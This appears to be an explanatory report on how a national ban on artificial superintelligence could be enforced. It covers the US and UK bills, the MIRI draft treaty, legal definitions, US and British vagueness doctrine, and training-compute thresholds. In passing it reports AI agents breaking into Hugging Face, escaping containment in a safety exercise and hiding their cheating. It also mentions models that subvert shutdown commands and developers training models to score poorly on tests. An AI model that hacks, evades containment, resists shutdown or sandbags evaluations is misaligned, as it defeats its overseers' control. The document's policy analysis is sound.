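# Enforcing a National Ban on Superintelligence Development

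## What a national ban on superintelligence would have to do

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is artificial intelligence that exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks. It is still theoretical, but many AI companies openly aim to build it, and some of their researchers think it could kill everyone. A national ban would make it a crime to develop or run such a system within one country's borders. In September 2026, legislators introduced bills to do this in the US Congress and the UK Parliament, but neither has become law.

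Unlike most criminal laws, which can be enforced after a crime, a ban on superintelligence has to work before anyone builds one, because its supporters fear that no court could control a finished superintelligence. The ban therefore has to restrict the steps that lead to superintelligence, and companies take most of the same steps to make ordinary AI products.

### How companies build a frontier model

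A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. To build one, a developer needs thousands of specialized chips in a data center, wired together to work as a single machine. The developer uses this machine for a training run, in which a program feeds the model text and other data, compares the model's predictions with the real continuation, and adjusts the numbers inside the model to make its predictions slightly better. The program repeats this for weeks or months, over a vast body of data.

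The adjusted numbers are the model's weights. A large model has hundreds of billions to trillions of them, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. No engineer writes the weights by hand, and nobody can reliably tell from them what the model will do.

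Engineers measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it performs, called FLOP. The US bill sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training, though in practice a developer gets perhaps 40 percent of that. At this rate, 10,000 H100s would reach the threshold in about 29 days.

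After the first long training run, developers fine-tune the model by training it further on narrower material, and they reward it for solving problems or following instructions. This later training can add dangerous abilities that the model lacked. Engineers call running the model to answer questions or carry out tasks inference, and the weights stay fixed during it. Inference needs far fewer chips per copy than training did, so anyone who obtains the weights can run the model without repeating the training.

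A state can see some of this much better than the rest. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so a government can start counting them at a short list of factories. Large data centers are hard to hide because they use a great deal of electricity. It is harder to tell what the chips are doing. A data center training a new model looks much like one serving an old model to customers, and an inspector needs records, access or monitoring equipment to tell them apart. Model weights are even harder to track, since a trillion of them fit on a few portable drives. A researcher who finds a more efficient training method may leave no physical trace, although the discovery lets the next developer reach the same ability with fewer chips.

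### The four jobs of enforcement

Any ban has to state the rule, detect breaches, stop them and punish them. In November 2026, the city council of Bloomington, Indiana, voted 7–0 for an ordinance that only partly stated the rule. It prohibited superintelligence, which it described as technology "vastly outperforming any human" and able to improve itself. Fred Cate, a law professor at Indiana University, compared this to outlawing drugs that are "too strong" without a way to know which ones those are, as Indiana Public Media reported in *Mocked city council 'superintelligence' ban aims to spur action elsewhere* (2026). Dave Rollo, the councilmember who wrote the ordinance, conceded that the city could not yet enforce it. He wanted hundreds of cities to copy it so that higher legislatures would have to address the issue.

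Mayor Kerry Thomson announced a veto on November 19. According to Indiana Public Media's *Mayor Thomson vetoes superintelligence ordinance* (2026), she objected that the ordinance didn't establish how the city would identify violations, what authority it had over them, or what enforcement would require. She was also troubled that the city might have to monitor private digital activity. Rollo himself had dismissed punishment as a tool because a fine of $2,500 a day would mean nothing to OpenAI, but he thought a local law might support an injunction, a court order to stop.

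A national government has far more powers than a city. It can license companies, search premises, control imports and imprison people. It still has to do all four jobs, and each depends on the others. A long prison sentence won't deter people who expect to go unnoticed. Detection helps little if an agency learns of a training run in its second week but a court doesn't hear the case until the following year. If the ban's supporters are right about the danger, stopping development matters more than punishing it, because punishment afterwards would come too late to protect anyone.

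If a developer has already produced forbidden weights, stopping requires switching off the machine and also finding and destroying every copy of the weights.

### The US bill

In March 2026, Sen. Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced a bill to halt the construction of new data centers until Congress passed AI safeguards (U.S. Senate, 2026). On September 3, he and Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios, in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The sponsors pointed to recent admissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had broken into other companies' systems. They also argued in their announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*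 (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), that the companies had promised to stop if their models outpaced their safeguards but had not backed up that promise.

Sanders introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, on September 23, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. The bill combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause, which differ in scope.

The bill would ban superintelligence, which it defines by both cognitive performance and the power to destroy or disempower humanity. It would also ban systems with what it calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions.

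The pause applies to a much larger class of systems. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House text generally defines an advanced AI system as one whose training took at least 10^25 operations, a figure that a new secretary of artificial intelligence would adjust every year. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one that was not yet public. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules, so a president or Senate that was slow to fill the posts could prolong it for a long time.

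Once the department was running, developers would have to submit plans before they began work on an advanced system and obtain approval before they released it. An advisory board of experts would supply scientific advice. The sponsors' release of September 23, printed in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, gives the department three supervisory tasks:

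- monitoring frontier systems at every stage of their life for dangerous capabilities
- overseeing the removal of such capabilities, for example the ability to subvert a shutdown command
- overseeing the destruction of any artificial superintelligence.

People who broke the law could go to prison, and companies that broke it could be dissolved. The United States would also seek agreements with other countries against superintelligence and use tools such as export controls to prevent its development abroad.

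Several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* named Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who said he was not speaking for his employer. Their support shows that some people inside the laboratories are worried, but not how many of their colleagues agree.

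The Senate version went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation and the House version to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, and neither has left committee. In September the obvious obstacle was a Republican Congress. Democrats won both chambers in the November 3 midterms, which removed that obstacle from January 2027. Mesa (2026) reported in *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* that the party would have at least 54 Senate seats and, by an Associated Press estimate, about 255 House seats. Rep. Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, one of the bill's original backers, soon called for the party to put a pause and a ban at the top of its agenda on its first day in power.

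Her bill is still unlikely to become law. President Trump has promised to veto what a Democratic Congress sends him, according to the Associated Press in *Democrats win the US House and Senate*, and an override takes two-thirds of each chamber. Even if every Democrat voted for the bill, it would need about 35 Republicans in the House and 13 in the Senate for an override. Most bills also need 60 Senate votes to reach a final vote. The sponsors can't count on every Democrat either, given the length of the prison terms, as Landes notes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*.

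The present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses. Unless Congress acts in the few weeks left, Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce their bill, under new numbers and perhaps with new wording. Democratic committee chairs could then hold hearings on it, which is probably the most the election result will make possible while Trump is in office.

### The UK bill

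ControlAI, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from superintelligent AI, wrote the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to the group's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, presented the bill to the UK House of Commons on September 8, 2026. He told the House that a superintelligence on British soil would be a "rogue power stationed inside our data centres".

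The bill would prohibit the development, deployment and operation of ASI, which it defines as an AI system that can seriously damage UK security because it is able to neutralize or get around the authorities. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the government would also monitor precursors, meaning resources or inputs that could materially contribute to ASI, and could restrict them. The bill would create new criminal offenses to enforce the prohibition and require ministers to seek an international agreement for a global ban.

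The US bill would stop a defined class of work at once and let it resume under license. The UK bill relies on powers over precursors, so its practical reach would depend heavily on how ministers used them.

Sobel's bill has support in Parliament but is very unlikely to become law. More than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it, as Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. The government had already declined because it did not consider a ban the "right approach", though it was exploring narrower measures against national security risks, according to Figueiredo (2026) in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. Sobel's is a private member's bill, meaning a backbencher sponsors it. Such bills seldom become law without government support and the parliamentary time that comes with it, as the law firm Pinsent Masons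 explains in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

The Commons scheduled the bill's second reading, the first debate on its principle, for November 13. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, the bill was unlikely to get much further. The Commons scheduled a separate debate for November 19, which Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described as the first in its chamber on regulating advanced AI. Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, planned to use it to call for binding rules and for British leadership of an international effort. As a backbench debate, it cannot change the law.

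### The MIRI draft agreement

Neither bill comes with a detailed account of how officials would find the chips or tell one use of them from another. The most complete plan for that work is the MIRI draft agreement of November 2025. Scher and colleagues wrote it as a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China, but a state that signed it would have to apply most of its measures to its own companies and researchers.

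The draft would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, one-tenth of the threshold in the US bill. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no approval. At the chip speed assumed earlier, a thousand H100s would reach the upper limit in about a month, and ten would reach the lower limit in the same time. The drafters chose low limits because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and they think setting the limits too high would be far worse than setting them too low. Some models released by 2025 already exceeded the upper limit, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

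To enforce the limits, governments would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and check how their owners use them. Methods include mandatory reporting, supply-chain records, power monitoring, inspections and whistleblowers. Separate prohibitions would cover research that advances toward ASI or that would make the agreement harder to verify.

A single country could borrow much of this draft and would find parts of it easier to carry out. Much of the draft's complexity comes from the need to convince a distrustful rival, whereas a government dealing with its own companies can use warrants and subpoenas. But a single country would lack the coalition, which Scher and colleagues regard as essential. They wrote that the plan would be technically sufficient "if implemented today" but that advances in AI could weaken it, and AI has advanced for another year since then.

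### Who opposes a ban

The most powerful opponent is US President Donald Trump, who treats AI as a race with China and told the UN General Assembly in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". His administration's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of new models before release, which the US bill would introduce. The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have called for more government oversight than Trump wants, but that would fall far short of a ban.

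One argument behind the talk of a race does not depend on Trump. It holds that a country that stops alone loses its lead and leaves the danger in place. Casar acknowledged that some people in the technology industry oppose a compulsory pause at home without an international agreement. The MIRI draft estimated in 2025 that a pause by the United States alone might buy around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. The draft concludes that the halt must be global, while the critics oppose starting at home. Sanders answers by citing the arms treaties that Ronald Reagan negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev, and ControlAI presents a domestic law as the first step toward an agreement. Both replies depend on other governments following, which neither bill can guarantee.

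Some people who fear superintelligence prefer a less restrictive policy than a ban. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, credited Sanders and Casar with confronting the issue but wanted "a more measured approach" and withheld his endorsement. The British government has also shown interest in targeted measures. Casar responds that voluntary commitments let each company decide how much risk to accept, and that no other industry is allowed to do this.

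Enforcement would also have drawbacks. Scher and colleagues favor a halt, but they concede that it would forgo useful AI capabilities, impose losses on industry and financial markets, and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, though they think fewer than the present course does. Thomson's unease about surveillance in Bloomington reflected the same problem on a small scale. The state must search further into private computers and laboratories when breaches are harder to see.

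## Writing a definition that a court can apply

Before officials can look for a breach, the law has to tell them what counts as one. Legislators can define a forbidden AI system in four ways:

- by outcome, such as the power to end human control over the world
- by general ability, usually in comparison with people
- by particular dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers
- by a proxy, meaning something easy to measure that tends to accompany the danger, such as training compute.

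The law could define superintelligence by an outcome, general ability, a particular ability, or compute, and a prosecutor would have to prove something different in each case. An outcome is closest to what supporters of a ban fear, but nobody can test for it safely. General ability is easier to test, although examiners have to combine results from fields as different as surgery and poetry. They can test a particular ability by itself, provided the law sets a limit for it. Compute is the easiest to check because it appears in a developer's records, but size alone doesn't make a training run harmful, and small runs can also be dangerous.

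The US bill uses all four, although it uses compute only to determine which systems its temporary pause covers. The UK bill defines superintelligence by outcome and relies on a list of dangerous abilities to catch developers earlier.

### How the US wording changed

The sponsors described their definition in two ways within three weeks. On September 3, Sanders and Casar proposed in a one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, to ban systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". The September 23 release, as the Orlando Advocate printed it, covers an AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains". According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill follows the later version but refers to most domains or tasks.

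The change from "match or exceed" to "exceeds" matters most. A machine that matches people across a broad range of work is roughly what AI companies call artificial general intelligence (AGI), so the first wording would have banned AGI as well as superintelligence. The second wording leaves a system exactly as capable as a person outside the permanent ban, though the pause might still cover it.

Unlike "a broad range", "most" requires someone to count tasks, and the count depends on how the tasks are divided. A model that translates between 100 languages can perform 9,900 translation tasks, one for each direction between each pair. A court that counted these separately would put a good translation program much closer to "most tasks" than a court that counted translation as one task. The published wordings also don't specify which humans the model must outperform. The average adult can't translate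 Finnish or write a compiler, so a model could exceed the average adult in most fields long before it exceeded the specialists in them.

The September 3 summary also covered a system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" the forbidden abilities. This phrase would prevent a developer from stopping one short round of fine-tuning away from those abilities and calling the system legal. It would also make the developer responsible for changes others might make, and a change that is easy for a large laboratory may be impossible for a hobbyist. The later release omits the phrase. If the bill omits it too, developers will have more certainty but also an obvious way around the ban.

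The outcome half of the definition also changed. The first summary included systems able to disempower humanity by "overthrowing or undermining" the US government. The release keeps "overthrowing" but drops "undermining", which might have covered an effective propaganda program. It also adds the power to destroy humanity.

Because "or" joins the two halves, a prosecutor would need to prove only one. In a blog post, *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the software developer Ganglani (2026) argues that the bill could therefore ban a narrow model that can design a pathogen but isn't generally intelligent. He is right that the second half doesn't require general intelligence. But the Los Angeles Times article describes a system able to "plan and execute" humanity's destruction or disempowerment, and a model that needs people in a laboratory to make its pathogen can't execute its plan. His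 reading fits better with the release, which describes the system only as having sufficient capabilities to destroy humanity.

Sanders has described superintelligence more narrowly than his bill does. In a post quoted by Axios, he called it a mind "smarter than any human, capable of operating independently beyond our control", which combines conditions that the bill treats as alternatives. A court would apply the statute's words and give little weight to the post.

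An older definition appears in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), which Sen. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced in September 2025. Congress Docket, a site that summarizes federal bills, lists long-term autonomous operation and superhuman cognitive performance among the definition's elements. Legisletter's summary, *S. 2938*, also lists long-term autonomous operation. If a court required both elements, a system that only answered single questions would fall outside the definition, however good its answers were. Someone would also have to decide whether "long-term" means a day or a month.

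That uncertainty matters less in S. 2938, which would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy rather than ban superintelligence. The program would report to Congress on whether AI systems might reach superintelligence and propose ways to prevent or manage it, possibly including nationalization. Developers of advanced systems who refused to take part would be fined at least $1 million a day, but nobody would go to prison because a model met the definition. The uncertainty would be a much bigger problem if legislators copied the wording into a criminal ban.

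Scher and colleagues describe superintelligence as able to surpass humans at all cognitive tasks, which is an even higher standard. This would be almost useless as a criminal definition, because a defendant could win by finding one task at which people still did better. Their draft agreement avoids the problem by basing its main limits on training compute.

### The British test

The UK bill defines a superintelligence by the damage it can do, without comparing it to human intelligence. In ControlAI's draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a superintelligence is any AI that "can cause serious damage" to British national security through its power to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The group had published this draft by May 2026, and it may differ from the version Sobel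 presented.

This spares the court from counting domains. It also fits the purpose of the ban better, since a machine that was brilliant at mathematics but harmless to the state would remain legal. But the verbs cover very different levels of power. Only an extraordinary system could neutralize the armed forces, while an ordinary burglar can circumvent the police. The requirement of serious damage excludes petty crime, but a narrow tool, such as a model good only at hacking, might still qualify if it could steal important military secrets without the intelligence services being able to stop it.

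The draft doesn't say how much damage counts as serious. California's law on frontier developers, which CounselStack reproduces, defines a catastrophic risk partly as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A British version could use similar figures to set how large the harm must be, though they wouldn't settle how likely it must be.

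"Can cause" is also hard to apply, because a model's power depends on what its operator gives it. The same model can do almost nothing on an isolated computer but might be dangerous with internet access, money and thousands of copies running at once. The court would have to decide which of these situations to consider, because the draft doesn't specify one.

### Proving a danger before it happens

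Lawyers would object that any definition based on outcomes is hard to apply in court. A prosecutor could prove that a system had overthrown a government, but by then there might be no court left to hear the case. Before the event, the prosecutor would have only predictions. Experts would disagree about whether the system could seize power, and the jury would have to be sure beyond reasonable doubt that it could, even though it had never done so.

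An experiment couldn't safely settle the matter, because a realistic test would recreate the danger and a test in a sealed environment may give misleading results. Axios reported that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, escaped containment during a safety exercise and tried to hide their cheating.

A developer who wants to obey the law faces the same uncertainty. If experts can't agree on whether a finished model is powerful enough to disempower humanity, the developer can't know in advance whether its next model will be.

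The usual reply is to define the offense by something that exists before the harm does. Drunk-driving laws set a limit on blood alcohol, so a prosecutor needn't show that the driver would have crashed. Similarly, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as a significant quantity, roughly the amount from which a state might make a bomb, and they don't have to predict whether it would be used to destroy a city.

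The reply depends on choosing the right precursor. Physicists know why a nuclear bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, but nobody has a comparable theory of which abilities lead to superintelligence, or how much of each is dangerous. A list of precursors will therefore ban some harmless work, and it may miss a route to superintelligence that nobody foresaw. Supporters of a ban can accept losing some harmless work in order to act in time, but a missed route is a problem for them too.

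### The UK bill's precursor skills

The ControlAI draft requires the home secretary to name four "precursor skills" in regulations. Each is an ability to do something independently:

- gain unauthorized access to computer systems or networks
- persuade, manipulate or deceive people into actions that a reasonable person would expect to cause serious harm, or that are materially contrary to public safety, public health or national security
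- obtain or control enough money, credit or revenue to acquire infrastructure, staff or other resources
- design, produce, modify or procure technologies that present a substantial risk to public safety or national security, such as chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

The minister could add further skills with the approval of both Houses of Parliament.

A system has a skill "independently" if it can use the skill with no more than nominal human involvement, or with people only providing resources, access or execution at the system's direction. The test also covers any other case in which a person lacks meaningful control over the material steps. Suppose an engineer tells a model to break into a network, gives it a server and a password, and leaves. If the model finds its own way in, it has acted independently, because it chose the steps even though the engineer chose the goal. The result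 would probably be the same if the engineer had to click "approve" for each request without understanding it.

The test concerns what the system can do, so a company couldn't escape it by selling a product that asks for human approval if the underlying model could do the job without that approval. The hard cases are those in which a competent person reads each plan, rejects some, and leaves the details to the model.

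The draft defines some of the skills very broadly. A trading program that earns enough to pay for its own cloud account arguably has the financial skill, since the draft sets no minimum sum. The technology skill extends to vehicles and robots that can cause physical harm, which includes most cars. The risk to public safety must be substantial, but the draft doesn't specify whether the risk of an ordinary road accident is enough.

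The draft makes it a crime to develop a superintelligence or to facilitate its development, intentionally or recklessly. A model would not be illegal just for having a precursor skill, but work designed to produce "a material improvement" in one counts as facilitation. In a recklessness case, the draft presumes a substantial risk if the work led to such an improvement. A prosecutor could therefore win a conviction against a developer without showing that anyone was close to superintelligence. The main definition would matter more in a prosecution for deploying or operating a superintelligence, because the prosecutor would have to prove that the system was one.

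This answers the objection about proof, but it relies heavily on the word "material". The draft defines the word only for a separate section on safety precautions, where an improvement is material if an expert in evaluating AI would consider it a meaningful increase. The draft doesn't define it for the main offense, which carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. A judge might borrow the definition from the other section, but applying it to the whole bill would remove the doubt.

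### The US bill's precursor characteristics

Accounts differ on what the US bill would do about systems with precursor characteristics, such as the ability to help design weapons, deceive humans or modify their own functions. Roll Call reported that Casar highlighted a ban on such systems. But Stan cites the sponsors' section-by-section summary, which treats a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign to watch for.

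Other statements from the sponsors don't resolve this. In the release that the Orlando Advocate printed, Casar said the bill would "immediately halt" capabilities such as developing biochemical weapons or building new AI in place of humans. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reported that he spoke of prohibiting the use of AI to design nuclear and biological weapons. That is a different and much narrower prohibition, because it would punish someone who misuses a model but leave the model legal.

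Descriptions of the bill are similarly inconsistent about systems that can resist being switched off. On September 3, Sanders's office said the bill would outlaw systems with abilities "like subverting shutdown commands", according to Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*. Under the summary that Sanders and Casar issued the same day, the new agency would supervise the removal of that ability. A developer could comply with the second rule by repairing the model, but under the first it might already have committed a crime.

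If these characteristics are grounds for a ban, they need narrower definitions. Almost any chatbot can deceive humans by bluffing in a card game or writing a convincing lie for a character in a novel. The UK draft excludes such cases by requiring serious harm or a threat to the public. "Modify its own functions" is also too broad. Ganglani points out that automated hyperparameter search, in which a program tries different settings for a training run and keeps the best ones, is a weak form of self-improvement. Casar's target is recursive self-improvement, in which models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input, so the bill could say that instead.

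### The American rule against vague crimes

A US court can refuse to enforce a criminal law that is too vague, because the Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take away a person's liberty without due process. In *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), the Supreme Court held that a law fails if people of common intelligence must guess at its meaning. In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), it put more emphasis on a second danger, that a vague law lets police and prosecutors choose their own targets. A ban on superintelligence could raise the same problem if its definition were uncertain, since a president could use it against companies he disliked.

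The most useful precedent for a developer is *Johnson v. United States* (2015). Congress had lengthened the sentences of certain repeat offenders whose earlier crimes involved a "serious potential risk of physical injury to another". The Supreme Court struck the clause down because judges had to estimate the risk posed by an imagined typical version of each crime and decide whether that risk was high enough, and the law gave them no reliable way to do either. A developer could argue that nobody knows how to estimate an AI system's chance of disempowering humanity, or how high the chance must be before the system has "sufficient capabilities" to do it.

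The prosecution could reply that, in the same case, the Court said it didn't doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what a defendant actually did. The AI system in a prosecution would be real, and the jury could hear evidence about it. This is a good answer for a system with obviously extraordinary powers. It is weaker for a system near the boundary of the definition, because jurors who judge a reckless driver know something about car crashes, but nobody has experience of superintelligence.

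*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) would also help the prosecution. In that case, the Court confirmed that defendants whose conduct a law clearly covers can't challenge it as vague just because its application to other conduct is unclear. A vagueness defense would therefore do little for a company that boasted of having built a superintelligence. It would have a much better chance if the company's model had beaten specialists in 55 percent of the fields on one expert's list.

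A broad law is also less likely to be struck down as vague if it requires proof of knowledge. Federal drug law covers substances that are "substantially similar" to listed drugs, which comes close to Fred Cate's example of a law against drugs that are "too strong". In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Court upheld that law against a vagueness challenge, partly because prosecutors must prove what the defendant knew about the substance. A ban could likewise require proof that the developer knew the facts that made its system a superintelligence.

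Drafters could also let an agency keep the list of what is banned, as drug law does. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court allowed Congress to give the attorney general power to ban new drugs temporarily. Congress could similarly direct the secretary of artificial intelligence to publish the forbidden abilities, the tests for them and the scores that would put a model over the limit, and to rule on a developer's plans before work began. This would give developers fair notice, but they could also train their models to score poorly on the published tests, so the agency would need to keep some of the questions secret.

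### The British counterpart

British courts can't strike down an Act of Parliament for being vague, but they do apply a principle of legal certainty. In *R v Rimmington* (2005), the House of Lords, then the highest court, said that no one should be punished under a law unless it is clear enough for them to know beforehand what it forbids. Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights imposes a similar requirement. The Human Rights Act 1998 requires judges to interpret legislation to fit the Convention as far as possible. If they can't, the higher courts can declare the legislation incompatible, but it stays in force until Parliament or ministers change it.

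The Convention standard is fairly easy for legislators to meet, especially when the defendant is a professional. In *Cantoni v. France* (1996), a supermarket manager complained that French law didn't clearly define the medicines that only pharmacies could sell. The European Court of Human Rights upheld his conviction and observed that people in business can be expected to take special care in assessing the risks of their work and to get legal advice about them. That reasoning would apply more strongly to an AI company with a large legal department.

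British security law already contains broad terms. The National Security Act 2023 punishes certain acts done for a purpose "prejudicial to the safety or interests of the United Kingdom". Judges used to this language probably wouldn't reject "serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" as too uncertain. The term "material improvement" seems more open to that objection because it is undefined, and an ordinary software update might make a model slightly better at several precursor skills.

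Under the ControlAI draft, regulations could make test scores evidence of a material improvement, but not conclusive evidence, so a developer that stayed below the published score could still be convicted. The drafters could fix this by adding a safe harbor, a rule that protects anyone who passes the official tests in good faith. This would make the law fairer, but it would also protect the developer of a dangerous model that the tests missed.

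### Whether existing models would qualify

The wordings give different answers for the leading models of late 2026.

| Wording | Would a leading model fall under it? |
|---|---|
| US summary, September 3: "match or exceed" across "a broad range" | Arguably yes |
| US release, September 23: "exceeds" across "most domains" | Disputed, and dependent on the human standard |
| US bill: able to plan and execute humanity's destruction or disempowerment | Probably not |
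| S. 2938: superhuman performance and long autonomous operation | Disputed, and dependent on what counts as long |
| UK draft: serious damage to national security | Probably not, though hacking ability makes it arguable |
| UK draft: skill in cyberattacks | Yes |
| US bill: precursor characteristics | Yes, on a literal reading |

OpenAI released its Astra model on the day the US sponsors announced their bill, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios. If AGI means matching people across a broad range of tasks, the sponsors' first wording might have banned Astra on its release date. Brockman had a commercial reason to praise his product, so his remark is weak evidence of what Astra can do, but it would greatly help a prosecutor at trial. A ban would therefore give companies a strong reason to describe their models as modestly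 as possible.

Ganglani thinks no current model is anywhere near general superhuman performance. He relies on benchmark results he collects himself, and notes that the best models still fail tasks a competent intern can do. Those failures would show that the models don't meet a definition requiring superiority at everything. But the later US wording requires superiority only across most domains, and a model can fail many of an intern's tasks and still meet that standard. The failures therefore don't settle whether any current model meets the bill's definition.

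The outcome definitions are harder to meet. The break-in at Hugging Face shows that AI agents can escape containment and attack another company, but not that they could disempower humanity or seriously damage British security. A prosecutor would need evidence that the same agents could defeat much better defenses.

The break-in is much stronger evidence of a precursor skill. The agents gained unauthorized access to a company's systems without a person directing each step. Under the UK draft, the developer would not be guilty merely because its agents could do this, but it would risk prosecution if it deliberately made the next version materially better at it.

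The US sponsors also believe that dangerous precursors already exist. In a release carried by the Orlando Advocate, they state that AI models can hack into computers, create new viruses and automate research toward smarter AI. Roll Call reported that the bill would ban every system with such characteristics. If so, it could outlaw products that companies already sell, although Casar said it would not pause all AI. Stan reported that the characteristics are only warning signs, in which case those products could stay on the market while the new department watched them. This uncertainty matters more to companies selling AI in 2026 than the definition of superintelligence.

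## Setting a limit on training compute and keeping it current

A limit on training compute avoids much of the trouble with definitions. Developers have to reserve and pay for chips before a training run starts, so they decide its size in advance and can tell whether it would be legal.

Compute is also somewhat related to ability. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that models' errors in predicting text shrank steadily as developers increased compute, model size and data together. But legislators can't work out from this trend how large a model must be before it can break into a military network.

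Specialists disagree about how much a law should rely on such a rough measure. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend it as a first filter for models that regulators should examine more closely. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so the thresholds governments have chosen will probably fail to reduce the risk. A badly chosen threshold can be tolerable as a filter, because an examiner can clear a harmless model that it catches, but it does more harm in a ban, where a company that crosses it commits a crime.

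### How to count the operations

For a language model, engineers use a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the model's weights. A token is a short piece of text, usually a word or part of one, and the training tokens are all those the model processes during the run. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to predict the next token. It performs about four more per parameter to calculate how each weight should change, for a total of about six.

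A model with 100 billion parameters and about 17 trillion training tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^11 × (1.7 × 10^13), or about 10^25 FLOP. The rule works well for real models. The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The rule gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the figure Meta published.

A statute should say that only the parameters a model uses for each token count when calculating training compute, because some models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for any one token. Counting only the parameters in use gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, well under the US bill's threshold, while counting all of them gives about 6 × 10^25, well over it. The lower figure is right because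 the chips skip the unused parameters.

An inspector who doubts a developer's account can estimate the training compute from the hardware. At the 40 percent of peak speed assumed earlier, an H100 performs about 3.5 × 10^21 operations in 100 days, so reaching 10^25 in that time takes about 2,900 H100s. The 40 percent is realistic, since Meta reported between 38 and 43 percent for Llama 3.1. If the chips could have done far more work than the developer declared, the inspector has a reason to look for an undeclared run.

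The measured size of a training run depends on how the law counts low-precision arithmetic and repeated calculations. An H100 performs about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a developer who trains with 8-bit numbers needs about half as many chips to reach the threshold in the same time. S. 2938, Hawley's testing bill, counts "integer or floating-point operations", according to Congress Docket, which suggests that an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one. Developers also sometimes repeat part of a calculation to save memory, which can raise the work from six operations per parameter to eight. Unless the law specifies whether repeats count, the two sides in a trial could disagree by a third about the size of a run.

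### The limits on offer

Stan reported that the US bill's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would still apply after the pause, when any company that built or sold a system above it would need a charter from the new department.

| Law or draft | Training compute | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | More than 10^26 FLOP | Compulsory testing program |
| US bill | 10^25 FLOP or more | Pause, then a charter |
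| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk, with extra safety duties |
| MIRI draft agreement | More than 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for later training | Prohibition |
| MIRI draft agreement | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| ControlAI's draft of the UK bill | Left to regulations | Depends on the regulations |

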